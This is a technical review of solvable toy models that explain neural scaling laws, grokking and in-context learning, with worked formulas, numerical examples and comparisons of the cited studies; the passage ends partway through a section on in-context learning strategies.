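Suppose that component $i$ of a kernel regression target has a weight of $i^{-1.5}$, meaning the amount of the target's variation that it accounts for, and that $n$ examples reveal the first $n$ components. The remaining loss is the total weight of all the others:

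$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-1.5} \;\approx\; \int_n^\infty x^{-1.5}\,dx \;=\; 2\,n^{-0.5}.$$

The remaining loss is 0.2 with 100 examples and 0.1 with 400, so quadrupling the data halves it. A model can learn roughly $n$ components from $n$ examples, which follows from kernel regression's test-error formula, where the learned fractions of the components add up to the number of examples. The premise that the weights fall as a power of $i$ is an assumption about the data. Adding up the tail only turns an exponent of 1.5 in the data into an exponent of 0.5 in the loss.

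Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, put a power law into the inputs of a random-feature model, because natural datasets show one, and obtained a power law in the loss. They found no scaling law in a linear model whose inputs are independent and vary equally. Without noise, the linear-regression error on $p$ equal components with $n$ examples is proportional to $1 - n/p$, so it falls in a straight line to zero at $n = p$. Even with power-law data, the scaling law ends once the examples or the weights outnumber the data's underlying components, which are finite in number. The loss then follows a different curve, which nobody had yet seen in language models.

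Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) added training time in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. They assume that the weight of component $k$ falls as $k^{-a}$ and its eigenvalue as $k^{-b}$. A kernel model's error in a component shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_k t}$, so by time $t$ the model has learned roughly the components whose eigenvalue is above $1/t$, which are the first $t^{1/b}$. Adding up the rest gives

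$$L \propto t^{-(a-1)/b} \quad\text{when time is the limit,}\qquad L \propto n^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)} \quad\text{when data or model size is.}$$

With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1.25$, the exponent is 0.4 for time and 0.5 for data or size. Since computation is proportional to model size times training time, the best use of 16 times more computation is to train about 4.7 times longer with a model about 3.4 times larger. Bordelon and colleagues note that practitioners had also found different exponents for time and size.

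Later work kept the assumption that the eigenvalues fall as a power law. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) keeps it and adds random noise and a penalty on large weights to the training. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) calls this power-law decay a key ingredient of scaling-law models and works out how it passes from the inputs through a layer of random neurons.

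### Skills and word frequencies

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn discrete skills, some of which the data require far more often than others. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) reviews this idea and explains that the total loss can fall smoothly even though the skills are separate. If the data require skill $k$ with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.5}$, and a network with room for $n$ skills learns the $n$ most common ones, then the loss from the missing skills is the same sum as before, so it falls as $n^{-0.5}$.

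In this model, a network can learn a skill only if it appears in the training data, and $n$ examples are likely to include only about the first $n^{2/3}$ skills. The loss therefore falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times in the kernel model. Enoch and Dohmatob report the general form of this exponent, $1 - 1/\alpha$ when frequencies fall as $k^{-\alpha}$, from earlier studies of models that memorize.

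Their own model predicts the next word from the current word alone. Each word has a fixed random code of $N$ numbers, and training changes only the map from codes to predictions. They assume Zipf's law, by which the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With plenty of data, the excess loss over a model of unlimited width falls as $N^{-(\alpha-1)}$ if $\alpha$ is greater than 1. If $\alpha$ equals 1 and the vocabulary has $d$ words, the excess is proportional to

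$$\frac{\ln(d/N)}{\ln d}.$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, widths of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 leave about 43%, 36% and 30% of the largest possible excess. Each doubling of the width subtracts the same amount from the excess, whereas under a power law it would remove the same fraction. If $\alpha$ is less than 1, extra width hardly helps until the width is comparable to the vocabulary size.

Enoch and Dohmatob measured $\alpha$ at about 0.94 in two large text collections, which is in the range where the loss does not follow a power law. So a power law in the data does not guarantee one in the loss. Their formulas closely matched the loss of the same toy model on those collections. This supports their mathematics for realistic word frequencies but does not test language models, which use much more than the previous word.

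### Power laws without power-law data

Other explanations do not need a power law in the data. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues showed that scaling laws follow if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but photographs of one object may differ in only a few ways, such as angle and lighting. If $n$ examples are spread over a surface of dimension $d$, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. A predictor that copies the nearest example's label makes an error proportional to that distance when the target is smooth, so its squared error falls as $n^{-2/d}$. A better predictor would have a larger exponent, but it would still depend on the dimension.

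It is unclear how this applies to text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) object in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that sequences of discrete tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read, have no obvious surface.

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features must overlap. Two random directions in a space of $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Doubling the layer's width therefore halves the interference between features, and if the interference causes the loss, the loss falls as $1/m$. According to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), Yizhou Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that superposition can produce a power law even when the input features have no power-law structure.

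Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law scaling requires power-law data. They built a synthetic language from a graph of about 8,000 points joined at random by about 50,000 links. Each sequence is a random walk that chooses among the available links with equal probability, and neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. When they trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point, the loss still fell as a power of both the number of weights (average exponent 1.03) and the amount of data (average exponent 0.75). A power law fitted these curves better than an exponential did, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for weights and 24 times smaller for data.

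| Explanation | Power law in the data? | What sets the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and random-feature regression | Assumed | How fast the eigenvalues and the target's weights fall |
| Skills learned in order of frequency | Assumed | How fast the frequencies fall |
| Random-feature bigram model | Assumed | The Zipf exponent, if it is above 1 |
| Data on a surface | Not needed | The dimension of the surface |
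| Overlapping features | Not needed | The geometry of random directions |
| Transformers on random walks | Absent | Unknown, since this is an experiment |

*Toy models of scaling laws, sorted by whether they start from a power law.*

### What the shared shape can show

The models in the first three rows provide little support for one another because they share the assumption that produces the power law. The lower half of the table shows that the power law has several possible causes. By Lehtinen's disconfirmation rule, the random-walk experiment shows that a power-law loss does not require power-law data. Natural language does contain power laws, though, and they may still shape the loss curves of real language models. When Barkeshli and colleagues made some steps of the walk more likely than others, a power law fitted the loss better, although the frequencies still did not follow one.

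A power-law loss curve in a real network is therefore weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms over the others, because each would produce one. Suppose that a network's loss falls as $n^{-0.5}$ with the amount of data $n$. The kernel model fits this with $a = 1.5$, the skill model with frequencies that fall as $k^{-2}$, and the nearest-example predictor with four-dimensional data. All three fit perfectly because each has a free parameter. Testing them requires measuring that parameter separately, before looking at the loss.

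Another way to test a mechanism is to look inside the network. In the kernel account, larger models do better because they learn components with smaller eigenvalues. Nikolaou and colleagues measure this with spectral position, the average of each eigenvalue's share of the kernel's total, weighted by how much of the current error lies in that component. If three components hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the total, the spectral position is 0.6 when all the error is in the largest and 0.1 when it is all in the smallest. In transformers trained on short stories and on images, spectral position fell during training, and larger models reached lower values, as the kernel account predicts.

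However, networks with frozen features stalled where feature-learning networks kept improving by strengthening their gradients. The idea that larger models reach weaker components carries over to these transformers, but the kernel models' assumption of fixed features does not. Other accounts in which networks learn the strongest patterns first might make a similar prediction, so the result does not specifically support the kernel explanation.

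### Measuring the exponent

Measured exponents depend on how researchers fit them. Suppose the loss is $1 + n^{-0.5}$, which is 1.10 at $n = 100$ and 1.05 at $n = 400$. Fitting a pure power law to those two points, without the floor of 1, gives an exponent of about 0.03 instead of 0.5. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent for the public Pythia language models by a factor of nearly two. They also refitted the data behind Chinchilla, a 2022 study of scaling in language models, and found that the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 depending on model size.

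Exponents also change with the data and the training settings. Barkeshli and colleagues trained the same kind of two-layer transformer on progressively more realistic text. The average exponent for model size was 0.98 on text generated from word-pair frequencies, 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer transformer and about 0.5 on natural text. The data exponent stayed near 0.5. On natural text, changing how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width moved the size exponent from about 0.35 to 0.5, although some other settings differed too.

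In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, Čadež and Kim (2025) trained networks to estimate three physical quantities from simulated images of a magnetic material. The loss fell much faster with more data than it does in language models, with exponents from 1.4 to 2.3 for one quantity, 0.8 to 1.8 for another and 1.2 to 1.8 for the third. All three tasks used the same images, so the inputs alone did not set the exponent. This is consistent with the kernel formula, in which $a$ depends on the target. In fully connected networks the exponents also tended to rise with the number of weights, perhaps because limited capacity keeps small networks from making full use of more data.

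The training rule can also change the scaling exponent. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) trained random-feature models whose input eigenvalues fall as $i^{-(1+s)}$. At $s = 1$, which they consider typical of language, the loss fell as $N^{-0.118}$ with gradient descent and as $N^{-0.314}$ with natural gradient, a rule that makes every component learn at the same speed. Doubling the model therefore cut the loss by 8% with gradient descent and by 20% with natural gradient. A stand-in for Muon gave an exponent of 0.308. With a flatter spectrum, $s = 0.25$, the gap was much smaller, with exponents of 0.296 for gradient descent and 0.351 for natural gradient.

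Gradient descent had 2,000 steps at every model size, while natural gradient jumped straight to the solution. In Bordelon and colleagues' model, a network that runs out of training time stops benefiting from extra size, so the low exponent for gradient descent may partly reflect unfinished training. Ramani and Jain did not test transformers. A better exponent should make an optimizer's advantage grow with scale, but they cite a study in which Muon's advantage over AdamW, a standard training rule, shrank from about 1.4 times at smaller scales to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights.

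*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured a related effect in a GPT-2-style transformer with 160 million weights. As its layers became wider, the effective number of directions they used grew faster under training rules that even out the components of each update than under AdamW. The growth exponents describe the layers, not the loss.

### Predicting the exponent in advance

Cagnetta and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict an exponent from the data. They assume that language models improve with more data mainly by learning to use tokens from further back. Two statistics of the text then determine the exponent. The correlation between tokens $m$ positions apart falls as $m^{-\beta}$, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $m$, falls toward its floor as $m^{-\gamma}$.

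In a sample of $n$ tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about $n^{-1/2}$. A network can detect a correlation only if it exceeds the noise, so the furthest useful distance $m^*$ satisfies $(m^*)^{-\beta} = n^{-1/2}$, which gives $m^* = n^{1/(2\beta)}$. The uncertainty that remains at that distance is

$$L - E \;\propto\; (m^*)^{-\gamma} \;=\; n^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$ give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, taken from Wikipedia, the measured values are 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. Halving the excess loss would therefore take about 42 times as much data from TinyStories and about 140 times as much from WikiText.

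They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margin of error over most of the range they fitted. Rescaling by the two statistics also brought the loss curves for different context lengths roughly onto one curve, which is a harder test than matching a single slope. These results are better evidence than a fit after the fact, because nobody adjusted a number to match the final loss curve.

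However, the prediction is not fully independent of the networks. Nobody can count enough long passages to measure the uncertainty directly, so the estimate of $\gamma$ comes from the losses of trained language models. Still, several kinds of model, including some non-transformers, gave similar values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The useful distance in these experiments was also only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than the context that the largest models use.

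The rescaling that lined up the curves also multiplies the raw loss by $m^{\gamma}$, which treats the floor as negligible. Barkeshli and colleagues, who fitted a floor, found data exponents near 0.5 for two-layer transformers. Their texts and networks were different, but some of the gap in exponents could come from the fitting.

Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because it requires a network to learn quickly how to use the words within its reach. If they are right, the kernel models at the top of the table produce a power law, but by a different mechanism from the one in language models.

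Simon and colleagues consider this theory progress but conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict exponents in advance across realistic settings. They call such a prediction the decisive test of any theory of scaling laws. They also observe that measured exponents do not look like the simple fractions that an elementary dimensional argument would give.

Liu and Gore (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents in current language models, so the exponents hardly depend on the data, which affect only the coefficients, such as $B$ in the formula above. They attribute the exponent of one third for training time to the function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities, and the exponent of one for width to superposition. They also argue that the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth because the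 layers of a transformer average out one another's errors.

Barkeshli and colleagues' size exponents fell by about half as the text became more realistic. This is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless two-layer transformers are too small for it to apply. A more direct test would be to train large transformers on several kinds of text, showing them each passage only once. Training time and data would then grow together, so Liu and Gore's account would give an exponent of one third on every text, while Cagnetta and colleagues' formula would give a smaller one that differs between stories and encyclopedia articles.

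## Grokking in many small models

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a model has fitted its training data. Like a power-law loss curve, it can have more than one cause. Researchers have found it in transformers, linear models, ridge regression and Gaussian processes. Because these models are small, researchers can change one setting at a time and check whether the cause is the same in each.

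### Transformers on modular arithmetic

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. It answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalizing to the other half for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become equally accurate there. Generalization took longer with smaller training sets. In a task about combining permutations, with 25–30% of the table available for training, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%.

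Neel Nanda and colleagues took a transformer of this kind apart in 2023. According to Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, it had learned to add with trigonometric identities. If each number stands for an angle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, which wrap around a circle just as modular numbers do. The identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

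gives the cosine of the sum from quantities that the network can compute for each number separately. Training first produced memorized answers. The trigonometric algorithm then grew gradually, and finally the memorized answers disappeared. Nanda and colleagues thought that weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, probably drove the growth of the algorithm.

Weight decay cannot explain the best-known grokking run, because Power and colleagues left it out of that run to show how late generalization can begin. In other experiments, they found that weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried.

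### An accuracy threshold on a falling loss

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows grokking in a model that has no algorithm to discover. A linear student learns from a linear teacher with Gaussian inputs, by gradient descent and without weight decay. In a finite sample, the inputs vary less in some directions than in others, and the student corrects its errors slowly in those low-variance directions. These errors hardly affect the training loss but count fully in the test loss.

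Let $g$ be the number of inputs divided by the number of examples, as in the double descent formulas. If $g$ is below 1, then late in training

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{L_{\text{train}}}{(1-\sqrt g)^2}.$$

Both losses shrink at the same exponential rate, $4\eta(1-\sqrt g)^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The test loss therefore reaches any given low level later than the training loss, by

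$$\Delta t \approx \frac{1}{2\eta(1-\sqrt g)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt g}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the delay is about 41 steps at $g = 0.1$ and about 56,000 at $g = 0.9$.

Levi and colleagues measured the accuracy of a regression model by counting a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a threshold $\epsilon$. Because the errors are Gaussian, the accuracy depends only on the ratio of the loss to the threshold.

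| Loss divided by threshold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3% | 8% | 25% | 68% | 95% | 99.8% |

Accuracy rises 22 points while the loss falls from 1,000 times the threshold to 10 times, then 70 points as the loss falls by another factor of 40. The accuracy curve has a plateau and a jump, but the student learns in the same way throughout. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artifact of the accuracy measure rather than a transition from memorization to understanding.

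A threshold alone does not explain the transformer's grokking. Power and colleagues found that its loss on the unseen half of the table rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, whereas the test loss of Levi's student never rises. But a threshold could make a gradual change look sudden, and the trigonometric algorithm did grow gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends that when a thresholded measure jumps, researchers check whether the model's internal mechanism has changed too.

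### Slow weight decay

Weight decay has a clearer role when a model has more weights than training examples. Without it, gradient descent leaves the random starting weights unchanged in directions orthogonal to all the examples, which worsens predictions on new data. In Levi's model without weight decay, the test loss gets stuck at a constant value when $g$ is above 1.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that ridge regression groks in this situation when it starts from large random weights. Gradient descent quickly fits the training data. In directions orthogonal to the data, only weight decay acts, multiplying the initial weights there by $1-\eta\delta$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the strength of the weight decay. Test error therefore stays high for a long time before becoming small. The proof covers any teacher that the student can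 represent, provided there are enough examples, many more weights than examples, and sufficiently weak weight decay.

For $N$ examples with Gaussian features, $m$ weights with starting variance $\nu^2$, and an error target $\epsilon$, the time to generalize is at least

$$t_{\text{test}} \ge \frac{1}{2.02\,\eta\,\delta}\,\ln\frac{(m-N)\,\nu^2}{8m\epsilon}.$$

The default experiment had 100 examples, 1,000 weights, $\nu^2 = 1$, $\eta = 1$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. With these values, the bounds imply that the model fits the training data within about 1,500 steps but takes at least 12,000 to generalize. Making weight decay ten times weaker raises that minimum to 120,000 steps, while making the starting variance ten times larger only about doubles it. The times measured in simulations followed these patterns.

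Miller and colleagues found a similar dependence on a penalty in other non-neural models. They trained a linear model on two points with four inputs: $x$, which determined the label, and the distractors $x^2$, $x^3$ and $\sin(100x)$. The starting weights were 0.9 on each distractor and 0.0005 on $x$. Validation accuracy stayed well below training accuracy from roughly epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and caught up by about epoch 2,000. They acknowledge that linear regression grokked only under very specific conditions.

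They also used Gaussian processes, which resemble kernel regression, but here training adjusted the kernel. In one task, the label depended on three inputs hidden among 37 random ones, and the model grokked as it learned to ignore the random inputs. Removing the penalty on complexity eliminated grokking in both the linear model and the Gaussian process classifiers.

Miller and colleagues propose that training first reaches a complicated solution with low error, because such solutions are easy to find, and that the penalty then slowly moves the model toward a simpler one. In a transformer, the memorized answers would be the complicated solution and the trigonometric algorithm the simple one. To test this on neural networks, they added 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of six modular arithmetic tasks. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits, as expected if the extra bits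 made complicated solutions easier to find. They do not claim that every case of grokking needs a penalty.

### Slow growth of a useful feature

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues explained grokking without a regularization penalty as a late shift from the lazy to the rich regime. The network first fits its training data with nearly fixed features and only later learns features that generalize. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proved that large starting weights and small weight decay can produce a sharp transition of this kind. Xu and colleagues point out that, for a network that switches regimes, nobody has yet proved the whole sequence of early fitting, persistently poor test performance and eventual generalization.

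Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solved a simpler model with a similar separation between fast and slow learning. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One "core" input equals $sy$, where $s$ is small, and the other $d$ inputs $z$ are random numbers unrelated to the label. The model is

$$f = u\,v\,(sy) + w^\top z.$$

The weights $w$ quickly exploit chance correlations between the random inputs and the training labels. The contribution of the core input, $\theta = suv$, is a product of two weights and so has a slow start, like a component in a two-layer linear network. If $u$ and $v$ start out equal and there is no weight decay, then after the fast phase

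$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx 2s(1-g)\,\theta(1-\theta),$$

where $g$ is $d$ divided by the number of examples and is below 1.

With 400 examples, 360 random inputs and $s = 0.01$, test accuracy reaches 95% when $\theta$ reaches about 0.83. Starting from $\theta = 0.001$, this takes about 4,250 units of time. Making $s$ ten times larger cuts the time tenfold, although the core input predicts the label perfectly in both cases. Adding weight decay of 0.0001 increases the time to about 5,200, and weight decay above about 0.00017 prevents the model from ever reaching 95%. Gning and Dohmatob simulated a run with weight decay of 0.001, and it did not reach 95%, as predicted.

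### Telling the causes apart

The solved models respond differently to the same changes.

| Model | What changes slowly | Effect of more weight decay | Effect of larger starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear student, fewer inputs than examples | Errors in directions where the examples vary little | Little at first, then keeps the test loss above the threshold | Same as a stricter threshold |
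| Ridge regression, more weights than examples | Starting weights in directions orthogonal to the examples | Shortens the delay in inverse proportion | Lengthens the delay logarithmically |
| Core input among random inputs | Weight on the core input | Lengthens the delay, then prevents generalization | Larger core weights shorten the delay |

*How three solvable models of grokking respond to changes in training.*

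These differences allow the kind of test that Schupbach's account requires. If slightly more weight decay shortens the delay, the slow growth of a core feature is not a good explanation. If the delay persists without weight decay, the ridge regression mechanism cannot be the cause. Plotting test loss alongside accuracy shows whether a jump in accuracy is only a threshold effect on a loss that was falling all along.

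By Lehtinen's disconfirmation rule, grokking does not depend on weight decay, nonlinearity, feature learning or an excess of weights, because for each of these, at least one model groks without it. All the models share a fast part of learning that fits the training data and a slow part that improves predictions on new data, but this is almost the definition of grokking. The shape of the curve is robust, but that is little evidence for any particular mechanism in a network nobody has analyzed.

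The shared feature is still useful if researchers can measure how fast a model memorizes and how fast it generalizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested whether these measured speeds predict where grokking occurs. The predicted limit was a modulus of about 168, but five cases of grokking occurred above it, at 173, 181 and 191, so the prediction was only approximate.

Some explanations may also describe the same process in different terms. Miller and colleagues treat the replacement of memorized answers and the shrinking of weights as two forms of falling complexity. Researchers do disagree about the order of events, however. Ziming Liu and colleagues argue that a network generalizes once its weights have shrunk to a suitable size. Vikrant Varma and colleagues argue that the network first finds an efficient general solution, after which weight decay can shrink the weights harmlessly.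 *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) compares these views and finds some truth in both.

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained several networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. A two-layer network grokked on four of five random seeds, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and did not grok within 400,000 steps on the fifth. A four-layer network with the same activation function failed to grok on all five seeds with one group of settings and grokked on all five with another. Manir and Rupa conclude that weight decay is the main influence on grokking, and that grokking occurs only within a narrow range of it. However, the two groups of settings also differed in learning rate and width, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

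### From ridge regression to larger networks

Xu and colleagues checked which of their findings hold beyond ridge regression. In a random-feature network learning from a single ReLU neuron, weaker weight decay still delayed generalization, and fewer examples still made the network fit its training data sooner. But larger starting weights widened the gap between training and test loss without noticeably lengthening the delay.

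They then trained both layers of a ReLU network with 50 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 50 examples. The effects of weight decay, sample size, width and starting scale qualitatively matched those in ridge regression. But the target was zero for every input, so the network only had to unlearn its random starting function and did not need to learn useful features. The match supports the account based on slowly fading starting weights, but does not support extending it to tasks such as modular addition.

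Sample size seems to affect ridge regression and Power and colleagues' transformer only partly in the same way. Both fit smaller training sets somewhat faster, but as data became scarcer, the time to generalize grew steeply in the transformer and hardly changed in ridge regression. The transformer had to find a rule from fewer examples, and ridge regression has no comparable step.

*Omnigrok* (2022) induces grokking on natural data as well, including images, movie reviews and molecules, though in a slightly nonstandard setup and with a weaker effect than on arithmetic. It proposes that many networks with large weights fit the training data but few of them generalize, so a network that starts with large weights fits early and generalizes late.

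Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, make a broader claim, but mostly about accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. They trained a ResNet on small photographs from standard starting weights. Its ordinary test accuracy improved early, as usual, but its adversarial accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy by 200,000. They saw similar delays in other image networks and in a 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare. To get a late rise in test accuracy in a small ReLU network, they multiplied its starting weights by eight.

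They attribute both delays to the same process, in which the bends in the network's function move away from the training points and gather near the boundary between classes. They measured this in many networks, including a transformer trained on modular addition. None of the three solvable models in the table has such bends, so grokking does not require that process.

The evidence for grokking in large language models relies on a looser definition. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Li and colleagues in which a large language model generalized at different times in different domains, often well after its training loss had converged. The small transformers had fitted their training data perfectly, but a model's training loss can converge without a perfect fit. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that the conditions under which grokking appears are rare in practice,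 and they made a similar point about double descent.

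## In-context learning in different synthetic languages

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Like grokking, it may be one name for several mechanisms. For example, GPT-3 can read that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then complete a sentence about Marie Curie with "Polish". Nobody can list all the tasks that web text contains, so researchers train transformers on artificial sequences whose tasks they know exactly. Between 2021 and 2024, studies of three such tasks produced three different explanations of in-context learning.

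### Three tasks, three explanations

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used hidden Markov models, which generate symbols from a hidden state that changes at random with fixed probabilities. They created five of these models, called them concepts, and generated each training document from one of them. To predict the next symbol well, a network has to work out which concept produced the document. They argued that a prompt sets off the same inference:

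$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt}),$$

where $c$ runs over the concepts. Each example in the prompt makes the right concept more probable. They proved that with enough examples the predictions become as accurate as possible, provided that the concepts are distinct enough and the network has learned the training distribution exactly.

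In experiments with 50 symbols and 64 examples per prompt, a 16-layer transformer reached 85% accuracy. An LSTM, an older type of network without attention, reached 96%, so in-context learning does not require a transformer. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept, and also on prompts from new concepts.

Other researchers put linear regression problems into the prompt. Shivam Garg and colleagues had tried this in 2022, along with other classical machine learning problems. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, gave the network $N$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$, followed by a new input $x$. The slopes $w$ changed from one prompt to the next. If a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient descent step on the examples, it predicts

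$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

An attention layer can compute this sum by comparing $x$ with each earlier input and adding up the labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to $x$. In the experiments, a single trained layer of linear attention matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. From this, von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that a transformer learns in context by running gradient descent internally, though they expected their results to explain only part of a complex process.

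*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) uses Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each training sequence comes from a new chain, usually with two or three symbols. Suppose the prompt is AABABAABA. It ends in A, and the earlier A's were followed by B three times and by A twice. The best estimate adds one to each count, which gives B a probability of $(3+1)/(5+2) \approx 0.57$. A network that only counts letters would instead predict A, because A is twice as common as B in the prompt.

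A two-layer transformer can make this estimate with an induction head, a circuit that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had linked to in-context learning in language models two years earlier. In the first layer, each position records which symbol came before it. In the second, the current position attends to positions that follow earlier copies of its symbol and collects the symbols there. Edelman and colleagues saw the network predict all symbols equally at first, then count single symbols, and then switch abruptly to counting pairs. When they changed the training data so that single-symbol counts were useless, the network learned to count pairs much sooner.

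### What became of the explanations

Later work has challenged all three explanations. For regression prompts, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argued that transformers use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss, instead of gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural data. The two changed the model's outputs differently, and how they compared depended on the dataset and the number of examples. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained transformers did as well as trained ones on measures of similarity to gradient descent, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has learned to use it.

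Language models contain induction heads, but other heads may matter more for in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) disabled different heads and concluded that function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task, drive learning from examples. These heads overlapped little with the induction heads.

The Bayesian explanation did not easily account for results on new tasks. Xie and colleagues' networks could not learn them, but the networks trained on regression and Markov chains could. One important difference was that Xie and colleagues reused five concepts throughout training, while the other two teams kept drawing new tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) therefore varied the size of the training pool. Each prompt contained up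 to 16 examples of a regression problem with eight inputs, and the slopes came from a fixed set.

When the pool of training problems was small, the transformer behaved as if the slopes in the pool were the only possible ones, so it did well on those and badly on new ones. When the pool was large, it behaved like ridge regression, which is the best method if any slopes are possible. In the main experiments, the switch came when the pool had between 16,384 and 32,768 problems. Above that threshold, training on more examples of the same problems made the network better at new ones. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and adding layers raised it. Raventós and colleagues called the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because the best strategy for the training data is always to use the pool.

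| Study | Task | Training pool | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Hidden Markov models | 5 concepts | Fails |
| von Oswald and colleagues | Linear regression | New problems throughout | Succeeds |
| Edelman and colleagues | Markov chains | New chain for every sequence | Succeeds |
| Raventós and colleagues | Linear regression | Varied | Succeeds if the pool is large |

*How the training pool relates to performance on new tasks.*

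### One hypothesis tested on three tasks

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) tests one explanation on three tasks, with pools of 4 to 4,096 items. In the first, the prompt lists balls drawn from an urn and the network predicts the next one. The second is linear regression. In the third, the prompt shows labeled items followed by a noisy copy of one of them, and the network has to give that item's label.

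For each task, they defined two ideal strategies. The memorizing strategy assumes that the prompt comes from the training pool, and the generalizing strategy assumes that it could come from anywhere in the wider distribution that produced the pool.

Suppose the pool contains two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 30%, and the rest are blue. A prompt shows four balls, three of them red. The memorizing strategy gives the first urn a probability of 0.79 and predicts red with probability 0.78. The generalizing strategy adds one to the count of each color and predicts red with probability $(3+1)/(4+2) \approx 0.67$, which is further from the true value of 0.90 if the balls came from the first urn. Now suppose the prompt shows 100 balls from a new urn, 60 of them red. The memorizing strategy gives nearly all the probability to the second urn, which fits the data poorly but better than the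 first, and predicts red with probability 0.30. The generalizing strategy predicts 0.60.

In all three tasks, the transformers' predictions were close to the memorizing strategy when the pool was small and to the generalizing strategy when it was large. With pools of intermediate size, they generalized first and memorized later. Wurgaft and colleagues modeled the predictions as a weighted average of the two strategies, in which the log-odds of memorizing are

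$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

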